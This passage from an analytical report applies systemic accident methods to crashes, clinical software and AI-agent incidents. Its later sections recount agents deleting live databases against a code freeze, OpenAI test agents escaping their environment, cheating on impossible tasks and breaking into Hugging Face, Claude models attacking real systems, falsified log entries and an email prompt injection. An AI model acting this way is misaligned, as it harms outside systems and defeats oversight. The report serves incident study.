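|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Mostly Uber's technology and management; also the operator, Herzberg and regulators | The operator's failure is the probable cause; the rest contributed | NHTSA, Arizona, the state officials' association, Uber | Uber had already changed a great deal; Arizona had not changed its rules |
| Stanton and colleagues, AcciMap | 39, on eight levels | None | Standards bodies, governments, Uber, city planners, drivers | Published after Uber had resumed testing |
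| Same team, CAST | Control flaws from international standards down to the road | None | No list | As above |
| Same team, HFACS | The operator, Herzberg, Uber and the street; no regulators | None, though every level leads to "unsafe acts" | Calls for a risk assessment | As above |
| Macrae | 24 overlapping patterns, mostly within Uber | None; five groups side by side | Developers and regulators in general | Published after Uber had sold the division |

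The NTSB had already shifted its focus well away from the overseer by the first and third measures, without using CAST or an AcciMap. The academic analyses differ from the NTSB's mainly on the second measure, because they do not single out a probable cause. They also add motives, such as Arizona's wish to attract Uber and Uber's hurry to launch a taxi service, which help explain why the weaknesses the board identified arose.

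Because the AcciMap doesn't rank factors, it shows the missing international standards and the disabled Volvo braking in the same kind of box, even though the evidence for them differs. Simulations and a track test support the claim that the braking would have changed the outcome, but nobody knows whether an international standard would have. A manager with money for only one improvement needs to know that difference. None of the academic analyses can be credited under the fourth measure, because Uber had rebuilt its test programme before they were published.

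### Tesla: the same board, a different order

In Tesla's crashes, the person overseeing the automation is a customer, who must watch the road throughout while Autopilot steers and controls speed. The NTSB cites two of these crashes in its Tempe report, at Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. In both, the probable cause included the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation.

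The board ranked Tesla's design differently from crash to crash. For Williston, the board listed the design as a contributing factor because it had allowed the driver to disengage for long periods. For Culver City, it included the design in the probable cause. In March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla in Mountain View, California, steered itself into a barrier and killed its driver, who had probably been playing a game on a phone. The probable cause for that crash lists Autopilot's steering and the system's limits before the driver's distraction. The board adopted the Culver City, Tempe and Mountain View reports within about six months of each other, and only Tempe's probable cause leaves out the design of the automation. The ranking therefore depended on more than whether the overseer had been looking at a phone. Perhaps the board judged a product on sale to the public more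 strictly than a prototype that everyone expected to fail.

In a 2018 analysis of the Williston crash, Victoria Banks, Katherine Plant and Neville Stanton asked whether "designer error" might be a better description than driver error. They used a psychological model in which people's expectations direct what they look for, and what they see updates those expectations. A driver whose car has steered itself safely for many miles learns to expect this to continue, and so looks up less often. This explains the driver's behaviour better than carelessness does, but it gives little information about the budgets, deadlines or rules under which the designers worked. An analyst who stops at designer error has shifted the explanation from the driver to another small group of people.

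After Williston, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect and respond to a driver's loss of attention. Most replied with plans, but Tesla had not formally answered when the board met to discuss the Mountain View crash in February 2020. Macrae points out that by then another Tesla on Autopilot had driven under the side of a truck, in a crash nearly identical to the one at Williston.

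### When nobody sits at the wheel

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Its software had wrongly registered a side impact and was programmed to move the taxi out of traffic after one.

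The Cruise car had no overseer on board to blame, and the investigation that Cruise commissioned looked at the company. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in January 2024 on how Cruise staff had dealt with regulators. It criticised poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, whom Cruise had not clearly told about the dragging. The engineering consultancy Exponent reviewed the technical causes separately.

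Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a 2024 analysis that the outside reports left recommendations on safety engineering out of their scope. He drew such lessons from the same material, for instance that a driverless car should respond to a collision happening close by, and should not move after a crash until it has established where everyone is. His analysis is neither a CAST nor an AcciMap, but it covers both the software and the company's response. Although the car had no driver, the commissioned inquiry was not systemic. Cruise's lawyers followed events up to the company's leaders, but they were investigating what the company had disclosed, so they left an important part of the engineering for Koopman to work through.

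A test vehicle with no operator on board may still have a human overseer. By the time of the Tempe report, California required companies testing such vehicles to monitor each one continuously and remotely. Someone in a control room may therefore be the next person blamed for failing to notice a hazard, with a narrower view of the road than the operator had in Tempe.

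## What have systemic analyses found in clinical software and AI?

Unlike the car in Tempe, which had one overseer, a hospital may have several people check a computer's output in turn, and each can assume that somebody else would catch a mistake. In 2013 a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) all accepted an order for 39 antibiotic pills for a boy who needed one. Robert Wachter, the university's chief of hospital medicine, made this error the core of his book *The Digital Doctor*, as he explained in UCSF's *Robert Wachter examines highs and lows digitizing health care new book* (2015). The machines involved were conventional automation, which followed rules that people had written and used no machine learning.

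### The Septra overdose

The patient, Pablo Garcia, was 16 and regularly took the antibiotic Septra in 160 mg tablets. UCSF had set up its Epic ordering software to calculate doses by weight for children under 40 kg. The paediatrician's first order differed from the available tablet by more than 5%, so it came back for correction. The paediatrician then typed 160, meaning milligrams, on a screen that took doses in milligrams per kilogram, and the software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) puts the resulting order at 38.5 tablets and adds that clinicians often overrode the software's alerts.

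The software warned the paediatrician and the pharmacist, but both dismissed the warnings. They saw many alerts, and an alert for a slight overdose looked the same as one for an enormous overdose. The pharmacist was also doing several jobs at once in a noisy, cramped office, and trusted the paediatrician because they had worked together before.

The dispensing robot that packed the 39 pills could not recognise the number as unusual. The nurse, Brooke Levitt, thought it was odd, according to GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016). She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. When she scanned the barcode on the first pill, the system confirmed a dose of 39. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the pills. He had a seizure and nearly died.

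The barcode check compares the pills with the order, so it can catch the wrong drug but not a wrong order. In CAST terms, Levitt's process model was close to correct until the scan gave her misleading feedback. The hospital used the scanner as a safeguard, but that day it mainly weakened her justified suspicion.

Outsiders know these details because the people involved agreed to share them. In *The downsides of automating health care*, the physician who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel (2015) credited Wachter, the hospital, its staff, the boy and his mother for making the case public.

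### Six practitioners map the overdose

Six safety practitioners drew AcciMaps of the overdose for Igene's *Development and assessment of the reliability and validity of a proposed Medi-Socio AcciMap* (2021), a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow. Five worked in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and one in Greece. Each had up to an hour of training by video call, then worked alone from the same written account. Three used Branford's standard AcciMap, and three used a version to which Igene had added a list of healthcare categories, hoping to make the results more consistent.

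| Level | Factors, standard AcciMap | Factors, with healthcare categories |
|---|---|---|
| External | 2 | 1 |
| Organisational | 10 | 14 |
| Physical events and people's actions | 13 | 12 |

About half of the factors in each group are at levels above the people who handled the order, and some at the lowest level are working conditions, such as noise in the pharmacy. All three users of the standard method listed the ignored warnings, the similar-looking alerts and the lack of a maximum dose in the software. No factor at the external level appeared on more than one map. Igene points out that the written account contained little about regulators or other outside bodies, which left the practitioners with few facts for that level.

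The recommendations mostly concern the software and the workplace. All three users of the standard method recommended a maximum dose and a lighter workload in the pharmacy. All three users of the healthcare categories recommended better alerts, and two recommended policies that encourage staff to question a dose. Those policies would help only if someone like Levitt had a colleague free to answer.

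The practitioners' shared recommendations were all for the hospital, although Epic made the software and another company, First Databank, helped to create the rules behind its alerts. Four experts who mapped the same accident for comparison did make recommendations for First Databank. Two of them also called for laws and regulations to ensure that hospital software is fit for purpose, but they assigned this task to the hospital and First Databank, which can't make laws, and gave the regulator nothing to do.

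Igene then measured how often the practitioners agreed with each other and with the experts. The score is the number of agreements divided by the total number of agreements and disagreements, with half a point for a partial match on a factor. Researchers usually consider 70% acceptable.

| What Igene compared | Standard AcciMap | With healthcare categories |
|---|---|---|
| Factors, among practitioners | 39% | 26% |
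| Causal links, among practitioners | 16% | 26% |
| Recommendations, among practitioners | 73% | 45% |
| Factors, against experts | 46% | 32% |
| Causal links, against experts | 6% | 10% |
| Recommendations, against experts | 40% | 24% |

The healthcare categories therefore did not help, although Igene had expected them to. Practitioners found that some categories overlapped, and two people who noticed the same problem could file it differently. For example, one practitioner classed the software's lack of feedback about its default unit as a fault in how the software functioned, while another classed it as a problem with how it displayed information.

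The comparison is too small to justify rejecting such lists. Each group had only three people, who all analysed the same accident, and one user of the categories wrote entries as terse as "Order entry module – intelligence". Ignoring their choice of category, the other two agreed on 41% of factors, about the same as the standard group. The apparent improvement in causal links may not be real. The three scores behind that 26% are identical, pair by pair, to the scores for factors, which suggests a copying error.

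The standard group agreed far more about what to change than about which factors had caused which. This agreement gives a hospital some support for a change such as adding a maximum dose to its software, but the causal links drawn by one analyst may be too unreliable for deciding who was responsible.

### One missed result, investigated twice

*Applying CAST to a Healthcare Adverse Event* (Thomas, Harrington and Leveson, 2026) re-examined an incident that a respected US medical centre had already investigated by root cause analysis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, sponsored the project to find out whether root cause analyses miss important causes.

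A patient with breast cancer had tests before surgery, and one showed a critically low level of the hormone cortisol. The nurse practitioner or physician assistant who reviewed the results missed this, suspected a blood clot in the lung, and sent the patient to the urgent care centre. Staff there received the same results and also missed the low cortisol. Ten days later the patient's symptoms had worsened, and a cardiologist outside the medical centre noticed the low value. The patient recovered and had the operation.

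The medical centre named "human performance" as the primary cause, saying the reviewer had rushed and lacked expertise in cortisol. It recommended reminding staff to read such results carefully, and eventually changed the software to flag abnormal cortisol.

Thomas and colleagues asked why the reviewer had believed the result was normal. On the usual screen, most abnormal results appear in red and normal ones in black. The software did not flag cortisol, whose normal range depends on the time of day, so this result also appeared in black. Black could therefore mean either that a value was normal or that the software had not assessed it. The normal ranges appeared only when the user held the cursor over an asterisk. An alternative screen printed the ranges, but away from the column where readers would look for them, and readers still had to work out whether the morning or the afternoon range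 applied.

This also exposed a flaw in the medical centre's repair. The revised software always applies the morning range, 5 to 25 micrograms per decilitre, although the afternoon range is 3 to 12. It would have flagged this patient's result of 0.5, which is below both ranges. But it would miss an afternoon result of 21, which is well above normal, and flag an afternoon result of 4, which is normal. The medical centre added a note telling staff to check the range themselves for samples taken later in the day, so the overseer again has to do the task that had just gone wrong.

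One person's haste doesn't explain why urgent care also missed the value, though the reviewer may have rushed, and the cardiologist's success shows that a reader could catch it. Thomas and colleagues consider the original inquiry better than many they have seen in healthcare because it at least recommended a technical change. Their own analysis had the advantage of coming second, as did the CAST of the misnamed cities in Google Maps.

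Earlier hospital studies support the same conclusion. In *Application of CAST to hospital adverse events*, O'Neil (2014) applied CAST to a realistic but fictionalised accident that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had written to train staff in root cause analysis. CAST identified more kinds of causes than the department's own analysis, and more ways to improve the system. Two related papers concern heart surgery. In *A Systems Approach to Analyzing and Preventing Hospital Adverse Events*, Samost, Dekker and colleagues set out to show that CAST is a more powerful alternative to the models behind root cause analysis. In *When a checklist is not enough*, Raman, Leveson and colleagues drew on 380 consecutive complex operations over two years to examine why checklists sometimes do not prevent harm.

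Wong (2021) ran the most practical test, described in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*. Wong simplified the CAST procedure with templates and training, then had a hospital's own safety team use it to analyse an incident. The team identified unsafe decisions by department managers and the reasons for them, and learned more than it would have with the usual technique. But its members' confidence in their ability to analyse incidents hardly changed, so they might not continue using CAST without help.

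Leveson co-wrote or supervised all five of these studies, and people who already believed in CAST chose the cases and judged which analysis had taught them more. The results may still be right, and anyone can check the colours on a results screen.

### What reports on machine-learning devices contain

The software in the Septra and cortisol cases applied written rules. For learned models, the largest body of evidence consists of short reports to the FDA, which collects problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Between January 2015 and October 2021 the database received at least 266 reports about 25 devices that used machine learning. Researchers sorted these into problems with the device and problems with its use:

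| Problem | Reports | Reports in which a patient came to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 (93%) | 33 (13%) |
| Use | 18 (7%) | 10 (56%) |

Use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). A hospital manager could easily conclude that clinicians are the dangerous part of the system and need more training.

The reporting rules could also explain why use problems involved harm more often than device problems. Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports, and the law requires them to report a malfunction that could contribute to death or injury, even if nobody was hurt. They have nothing to report when a doctor misreads a result without consequences. If users had made 60 more harmless mistakes that nobody reported, counting them would lower the share of use problems involving harm from 56% to 13%, the same as for device problems.

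A clinician can catch a device's error before it reaches the patient, but often nobody is in a position to catch the clinician's own error. In 11 of the reports, users recognised a problem in time, for example by noticing that a calculated dose of insulin or radiation was too high. Most such catches probably go unreported, as the radiologist's did in the scan case.

"Device problem" can also mislead. It rarely meant that the learned model had made a mistake, so the figures are more informative about the equipment around AI than about AI itself. Algorithm errors were the main contributor in only 25 reports. Problems with the data going into the device accounted for 82% of all reports, and a single mammography device accounted for 69%. Many of the harmed patients received an extra dose of X-rays because a scan had stopped midway or produced a poor image.

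The reports are also too brief for a systemic analysis. One concerns a patient who died after an ultrasound scan did not show a failing heart valve. The user had set up the imaging presets instead of using the manufacturer's. A CAST analyst would ask why the device accepted settings that could hide the failure, who had trained the user, and whether the manufacturer's presets had suited earlier patients. Another report, sent anonymously, linked an insulin-dosing program to a death but gave no details of the event, and the manufacturer could not confirm it.

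### How a form produces "use error"

The researchers who sorted the FDA reports put each one in a single category, based on the root cause the reporter had named or the most important factor leading to the event. This is a reasonable way to count, but it makes the statistics depend on the reporter's stop rule. If a hospital ends its inquiry at the person who pressed the button, the event enters the national figures as a use problem, and readers of the total cannot see what led to it.

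Jabin's *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, a viewpoint published in August 2026, argues that any classification of incidents has this effect to some degree. Suppose a doctor enters the same medicine order twice, in software whose layout allows it, and someone corrects the duplicate before the patient receives it. Depending on the form, a hospital could record this as a medication error, a data-entry mistake, a workflow issue or a software design problem. All four are partly true, but a form that accepts only one category separates the doctor's action from the design that made it likely. If the form prioritizes visible actions, the hospital will record the doctor's action.

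Jabin observes that this can assign responsibility to individuals without anyone intending to blame them. After a few hundred such entries, "use error" starts to look like a natural category of event, and managers respond with training. The form also hides how widespread a problem is. If ten wards use the same badly designed screen, the database may show ten separate mistakes by ten people. Jabin expects that using language models to sort written reports will make this work faster and more consistent, but will repeat the same simplification on a larger scale.

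The argument is conceptual and includes no count of how often forms mislead, but the Septra case shows how one could. The entry "Prescriber entered the wrong unit" would be accurate but would omit the default unit, the identical alerts and the missing dose limit.

Jabin wants hospitals to keep using classification, since they could not spot trends without it, but to treat it as the start of an inquiry. A small change to a form can help. If the hospital in the scan case recorded the software version and the scanner with every missed bleed, somebody could notice that the misses clustered on one machine after an update.

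### Looking for harm in advance

Some analysts have used STPA to look for hazards in clinical AI before an accident. In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) used it on software that suggests a diagnosis and explains its reasons. They identified 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. In one scenario, the explanation is technically correct, but the clinician misunderstands it because it doesn't match how they think about the disease.

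One of the team's safety constraints is "Clinician must not rely too heavily on CADx system", where CADx is the diagnostic software. This is hardly different from telling the radiologist to be more alert, although the team then translates such constraints into screen features, such as a confidence score and prompts to reconsider. The control structure centres on the clinician and the software, with no managers, supplier or regulator, and the team deliberately excluded faults in the data and the algorithm. An STPA with those limits could not have predicted the invented hospital's staffing cut or its faulty update.

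Hagiwara and colleagues also propose a warning for when two methods of explaining the software's answer disagree. They tested the idea on 40 images of moles and melanomas. One pair of methods highlights the parts of the image that influenced the answer, and the highlighted areas overlapped by an average of only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat 0.4 or below as low agreement, so nearly every image would trigger the warning. In their example, the software confidently labels an atypical mole as melanoma, and a score of 0.363 is meant to make the clinician look again, though it is almost three times the average.

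If the warning relied on this pair of methods, clinicians would soon learn to dismiss it, as the staff at UCSF had done with theirs. A second pair, which compares the medical concepts behind an answer, agreed more often, with an average of 0.70. It might give a more selective warning. The team has not yet tested the screen with clinicians but plans to.

It is unclear how often anyone has used CAST or AcciMap to analyze actual harm from machine learning in a clinic. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has applied CAST to AI failures more generally. *Applications of CAST to Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025) takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, which give an analyst little information. One entry in the AI Incident Database (2026) concerns a sepsis alert that nearly led to harm at a hospital in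 Henderson, Nevada. The entry is based on a single press article, which dates the event only to "a few years" earlier, and it lists the developer of the alert as unknown. An analyst starting a CAST from that entry could not name the company that belongs in the second column of the control structure or find out what its engineers believed.

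## Whom and what do accounts of AI-agent failures blame?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands or changing files. Its software usually logs each action, and often the text the model generated while working out what to do, so an investigator has far more to read than the single press article available on the sepsis alert. Published accounts of agents' accidents still disagree about the cause, variously blaming the user, the model, the permissions it was given, and the organisation that ran it.

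### Deleted data and outages

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the database holding the live records of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and did not blame the customer. The company said it would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not make changes. These remedies imply that the cause was the agent's access to live data, which only an instruction in the conversation had protected.

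In April 2026 another coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, spoke of systemic failures. By his account, the agent found an access token created for a different purpose, the hosting company's system accepted it for a deletion without asking for confirmation, and that company kept the backups alongside the data. His explanation mostly concerns suppliers, though it covers much more than one bad decision by a model. A CAST analyst would also ask why PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it, and whether the company kept recent copies of its data elsewhere.

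Amazon's accounts of its outages differ depending on the audience. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business followed changes made by the company's own coding agent. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. In March, internal documents about a run of outages at its shopping site cited AI-assisted changes among the factors. Publicly, Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool drew from an outdated internal page.

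An agent can do damage only if somebody has given it access and it then uses that access badly, so "access settings" and "AI" are both part of the explanation. Calling the result user error blames the engineer for both and leaves out why engineers were using the tools so widely. Amazon had reportedly set a target for the share of its developers who should use AI for coding every week, the kind of incentive an AcciMap would place at the level of company management.

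### Was the remedy more approval?

After the December outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Financial Times later reported that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes made by junior colleagues. Both measures give overseers more to check. Suppose an engineer approves 200 of an agent's actions a day, and one action in 10,000 would do serious damage. Checking each action for 30 seconds would take 100 minutes a day, and the engineer would see a dangerous one about once every 50 working days. The radiologist in the scan case had a better chance of staying alert, because there was a missed bleed in one of every 214 scans.

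Approval also has to come before the action. Nobody watching the PocketOS agent could have read the command, understood it and stopped it within nine seconds. Replit's separation of databases works even when the overseer is tired, and people then need to approve only the few actions that have to touch live data. If Amazon corrected the access settings it had blamed, that may have done more to prevent another failure than the extra reviews did.

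### The laboratories' incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit a known weakness in a program. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Two reports followed on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' conduct and was written for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. OpenAI's own technical report also covers the company's security and response.

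OpenAI's first disclosure had led Anthropic to search its own records. It found four incidents in which one of its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests built by a partner company. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

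Anthropic has published three accounts of these events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared in July, before the company had found the fourth incident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed in August, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September. The table separates each account's statements about the model from its statements about people.

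| Account | The model's conduct | Test set-up and training | Monitoring and management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues | Agents cooperated to cheat, and joined the attack although their reasoning recognised it as out of scope | Many tasks were impossible; a shared service let agents find each other | Outside the agreed scope |
| OpenAI | Agents looked for unintended ways to score, persisted for a long time and followed other agents' messages | Impossible tasks; training had rewarded similar cheating | Staff saw early signs, but leaders did not grasp their significance |
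| Anthropic, July | Models took real systems for part of the exercise; one carried on after recognising that its target was real | A misunderstanding with the partner left the internet open; the prompt set no limits on where to search | Nobody had checked every connection or watched the logs live |
| Anthropic, August | Motivated reasoning and recklessness | Some training tasks rewarded cheating | Vetting fell behind; monitoring largely missed tests run by partners |
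| Anthropic, September | Biased reasoning and recklessness, described at length | The open connection; no single cause found in training | Tests before release gave no warning |

### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. This is another "failed to notice" explanation, with a company as the overseer. OpenAI's timeline shows why it explains too little.

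Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a shared software-installation service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the service down, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents had reached the internet again by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

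OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, who decided to resume the evaluations, or whether a deadline influenced either decision. It says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

The company reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, and agents with a larger reasoning budget were also more likely to use the board. But an agent given an impossible task can get a passing score only by cheating.

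In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader argued for retiring ExploitGym because of its impossible tasks. That would partly blame the people who wrote the benchmark, although OpenAI chose to run it, give some agents far more time than its products allow, and connect all the agents to one shared service.

OpenAI also looked for causes in training. In one case, an agent exploited a flaw in a task's set-up to copy the answer it was supposed to work out. The training process rewarded this, which makes similar behaviour more likely. Probing for such flaws became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. By this account, OpenAI had unintentionally taught the agents some of what they did.

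Wijk and colleagues could not check that explanation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to ask which "motives" lay behind an agent's misconduct and how training and deployment had produced them. The terms agreed with OpenAI covered the agents' reasoning but not its origin in training, the effectiveness of safeguards or OpenAI's planned repairs. The METR report contains a great deal about the agents but almost nothing about the decision of 27 June.

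### From a misled model to a reckless one

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to tools. Claude had been told there was no internet, so, according to Anthropic, it "believed" that the real systems were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements.

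In the most serious incident, a model named Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic's researchers ran an experiment to test whether this explained its behavior.

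The researchers first showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model's reasoning in the original run clearly reached that judgment about 1% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, which nobody had done during the test. Still, a gap this large suggests that the model was not simply unable to tell.

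The researchers then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, changing the evidence it saw. When there were stronger signs that the system was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

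This result fits poorly with CAST, in which an analyst expects a better process model to lead to a better action. The researchers changed what the AI model wrote about its situation, but its behaviour hardly changed. Its stated belief may have been closer to a justification for its behaviour than a reason for it. Anthropic warns that its replays do not perfectly reproduce the original environment and that it relied on other models to grade the results.

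In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its most recent model had stopped by itself once it recognised that its target was real. When the researchers reran that incident from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck.

The July and September explanations are both needed. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the partner's tests had been isolated as planned. Closing the connection would have protected the outside companies, but the model would have remained just as reckless and could have behaved the same way in another badly configured system.

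The August account gives the most detail about organisational causes. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. Some flawed tasks stayed in training too long because human reviewers, who are also overseers, dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic acknowledges that it had more problems than it could handle, but does not say how many warnings each reviewer handled or why it needed so many new tasks so quickly. Its remedy includes stricter criteria for dismissing a warning, which will help only if reviewers have time to apply them.

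Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks, and in simulations the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The experiment shows that these tasks can produce the behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5. The September assessment found that biased reasoning had not become more common over the training runs it examined.

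### What a model's confession is worth

After deleting Lemkin's data, the Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked". It also wrote that the database could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded. The PocketOS agent also wrote a confession, which listed the rules it had broken. News reports quoted both confessions because they made good stories.

When an agent is asked why it did something, it generates an answer from the text in front of it, which includes the log of its actions and usually an angry question. The answer may be accurate, but the same process would produce a plausible explanation even if the real cause were something else. "I panicked" is how a person would explain such a mistake, and it doesn't help an engineer work out what to repair.

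In Anthropic's experiments, these answers varied with when the model was asked and who it was told would read its reply. The researchers paused the Mythos 5 record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. Acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. An investigator who asked only once, at the end, might have got a different answer by asking earlier or wording the question differently.

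Researchers have the most experience interpreting the model's reasoning and its answers to questions, so Anthropic still trusts these more than its newer techniques. That ranking is sensible, but a single answer given after the event is not good evidence of why an agent acted. The reasoning written at the time is better evidence, because the model generated it before acting and with no one accusing it of anything, though this reasoning can also mislead. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

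Action logs are stronger evidence, though agents can interfere with them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples were small, obvious tests. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity. An investigator therefore needs at least one record that the agent cannot reach, such as the network logs of the company it attacked.

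The length of the transcripts is another obstacle. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They gave most of the reading to other AI agents, and used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days on site. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described a plainly deceptive action without making the deception clear. The researchers found no sign that it lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

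### Excusing a model is different from excusing a person

In its July account, Anthropic cited a blameless postmortem culture and said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. This is generous to the partner company, but blamelessness means something different when applied to the model.

Companies avoid blaming engineers partly to keep them candid, but a model has no job to lose. Mythos 5 did admit more when the researchers promised privacy, as a frightened employee might, but researchers can rerun the model many times and need not depend on its candour. Companies also avoid blaming people out of fairness, because a person may have done their best in a bad system. Whatever a model deserves, leaving its behaviour uncorrected creates a practical problem, because the same model may be running in thousands of places and a tendency to explain away warnings will recur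 wherever conditions are similar.

Blaming the model also has a different effect from blaming an overseer such as the radiologist, because the developer made the model. If Anthropic concludes that Claude was reckless, it is admitting a fault in its own product, which raises the question of how its training allowed that fault, but if it concludes that Claude was reasonably misled, it clears its product. A sympathetic account of a model can therefore be convenient for its developer, whereas a sympathetic account of an engineer usually directs attention towards the employer.

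The reverse can happen if the developer and the user are different companies. A business that writes "the AI did it" may be protecting itself from questions about the access it granted. At PocketOS, the model's conduct, the hosting company's rules and the stray token were each someone's responsibility, and blaming only the model would have left the rules and the token in place.

### A framework for agent incidents

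Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, proposed a way to organise such inquiries before most of these incidents happened. They sort causes into three categories:

- **System factors** are features that stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
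- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear task, a tool with excessive access, or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour, and do not assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

Factors in the first two categories help cause those in the third, which lead most directly to the harm. In the PocketOS case, the token's broad permissions would be a contextual factor, and the choice to delete would be a decision-making error. An analyst who has filled in only the third category can therefore tell that the inquiry is unfinished.

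An investigator needs three kinds of record to test such explanations. Activity logs should cover the prompts, the outside information the agent received, its reasoning and actions, and messages between parts of the system. System documentation should include the exact version and a log of recent changes, and serious cases may require access to the model itself. Tool records should show what the agent could do with each tool, how it got access, and what the tool returned.

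Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025, to show how much is missing without these records. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information. Outsiders can tell from public notices that this could happen, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised them as foreign and obeyed anyway. These errors might need different repairs.

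The laboratories' incidents show why access to the model also matters. Anthropic could replay its incidents, and doing so overturned two of its July conclusions. OpenAI locked away the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in its attack, so Wijk and colleagues could read what the model had done but could not run it again. Locking away a dangerous model is reasonable, but a laboratory could still give investigators supervised access.

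The framework from Ezell and colleagues has no category for management or the overseer. They cite HFACS, a checklist with levels for supervision and organisational influences, but their own list of factors has neither. An analyst could use the list to record that training rewarded the wrong behaviour, but not that a company produced training tasks faster than it could check them. The on-call advice of 27 June would not fit any of the framework's categories, and the records it asks developers to keep do not include alerts, staff messages, rotas or the reasons for restarting a test. Ezell and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, and an analyst could add a fourth category for the people and organisations around the agent.

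### The Hugging Face incident as a control structure

The table below is an illustration, not a published CAST. It arranges facts from OpenAI and from Wijk and colleagues by controller, from the agents upwards.

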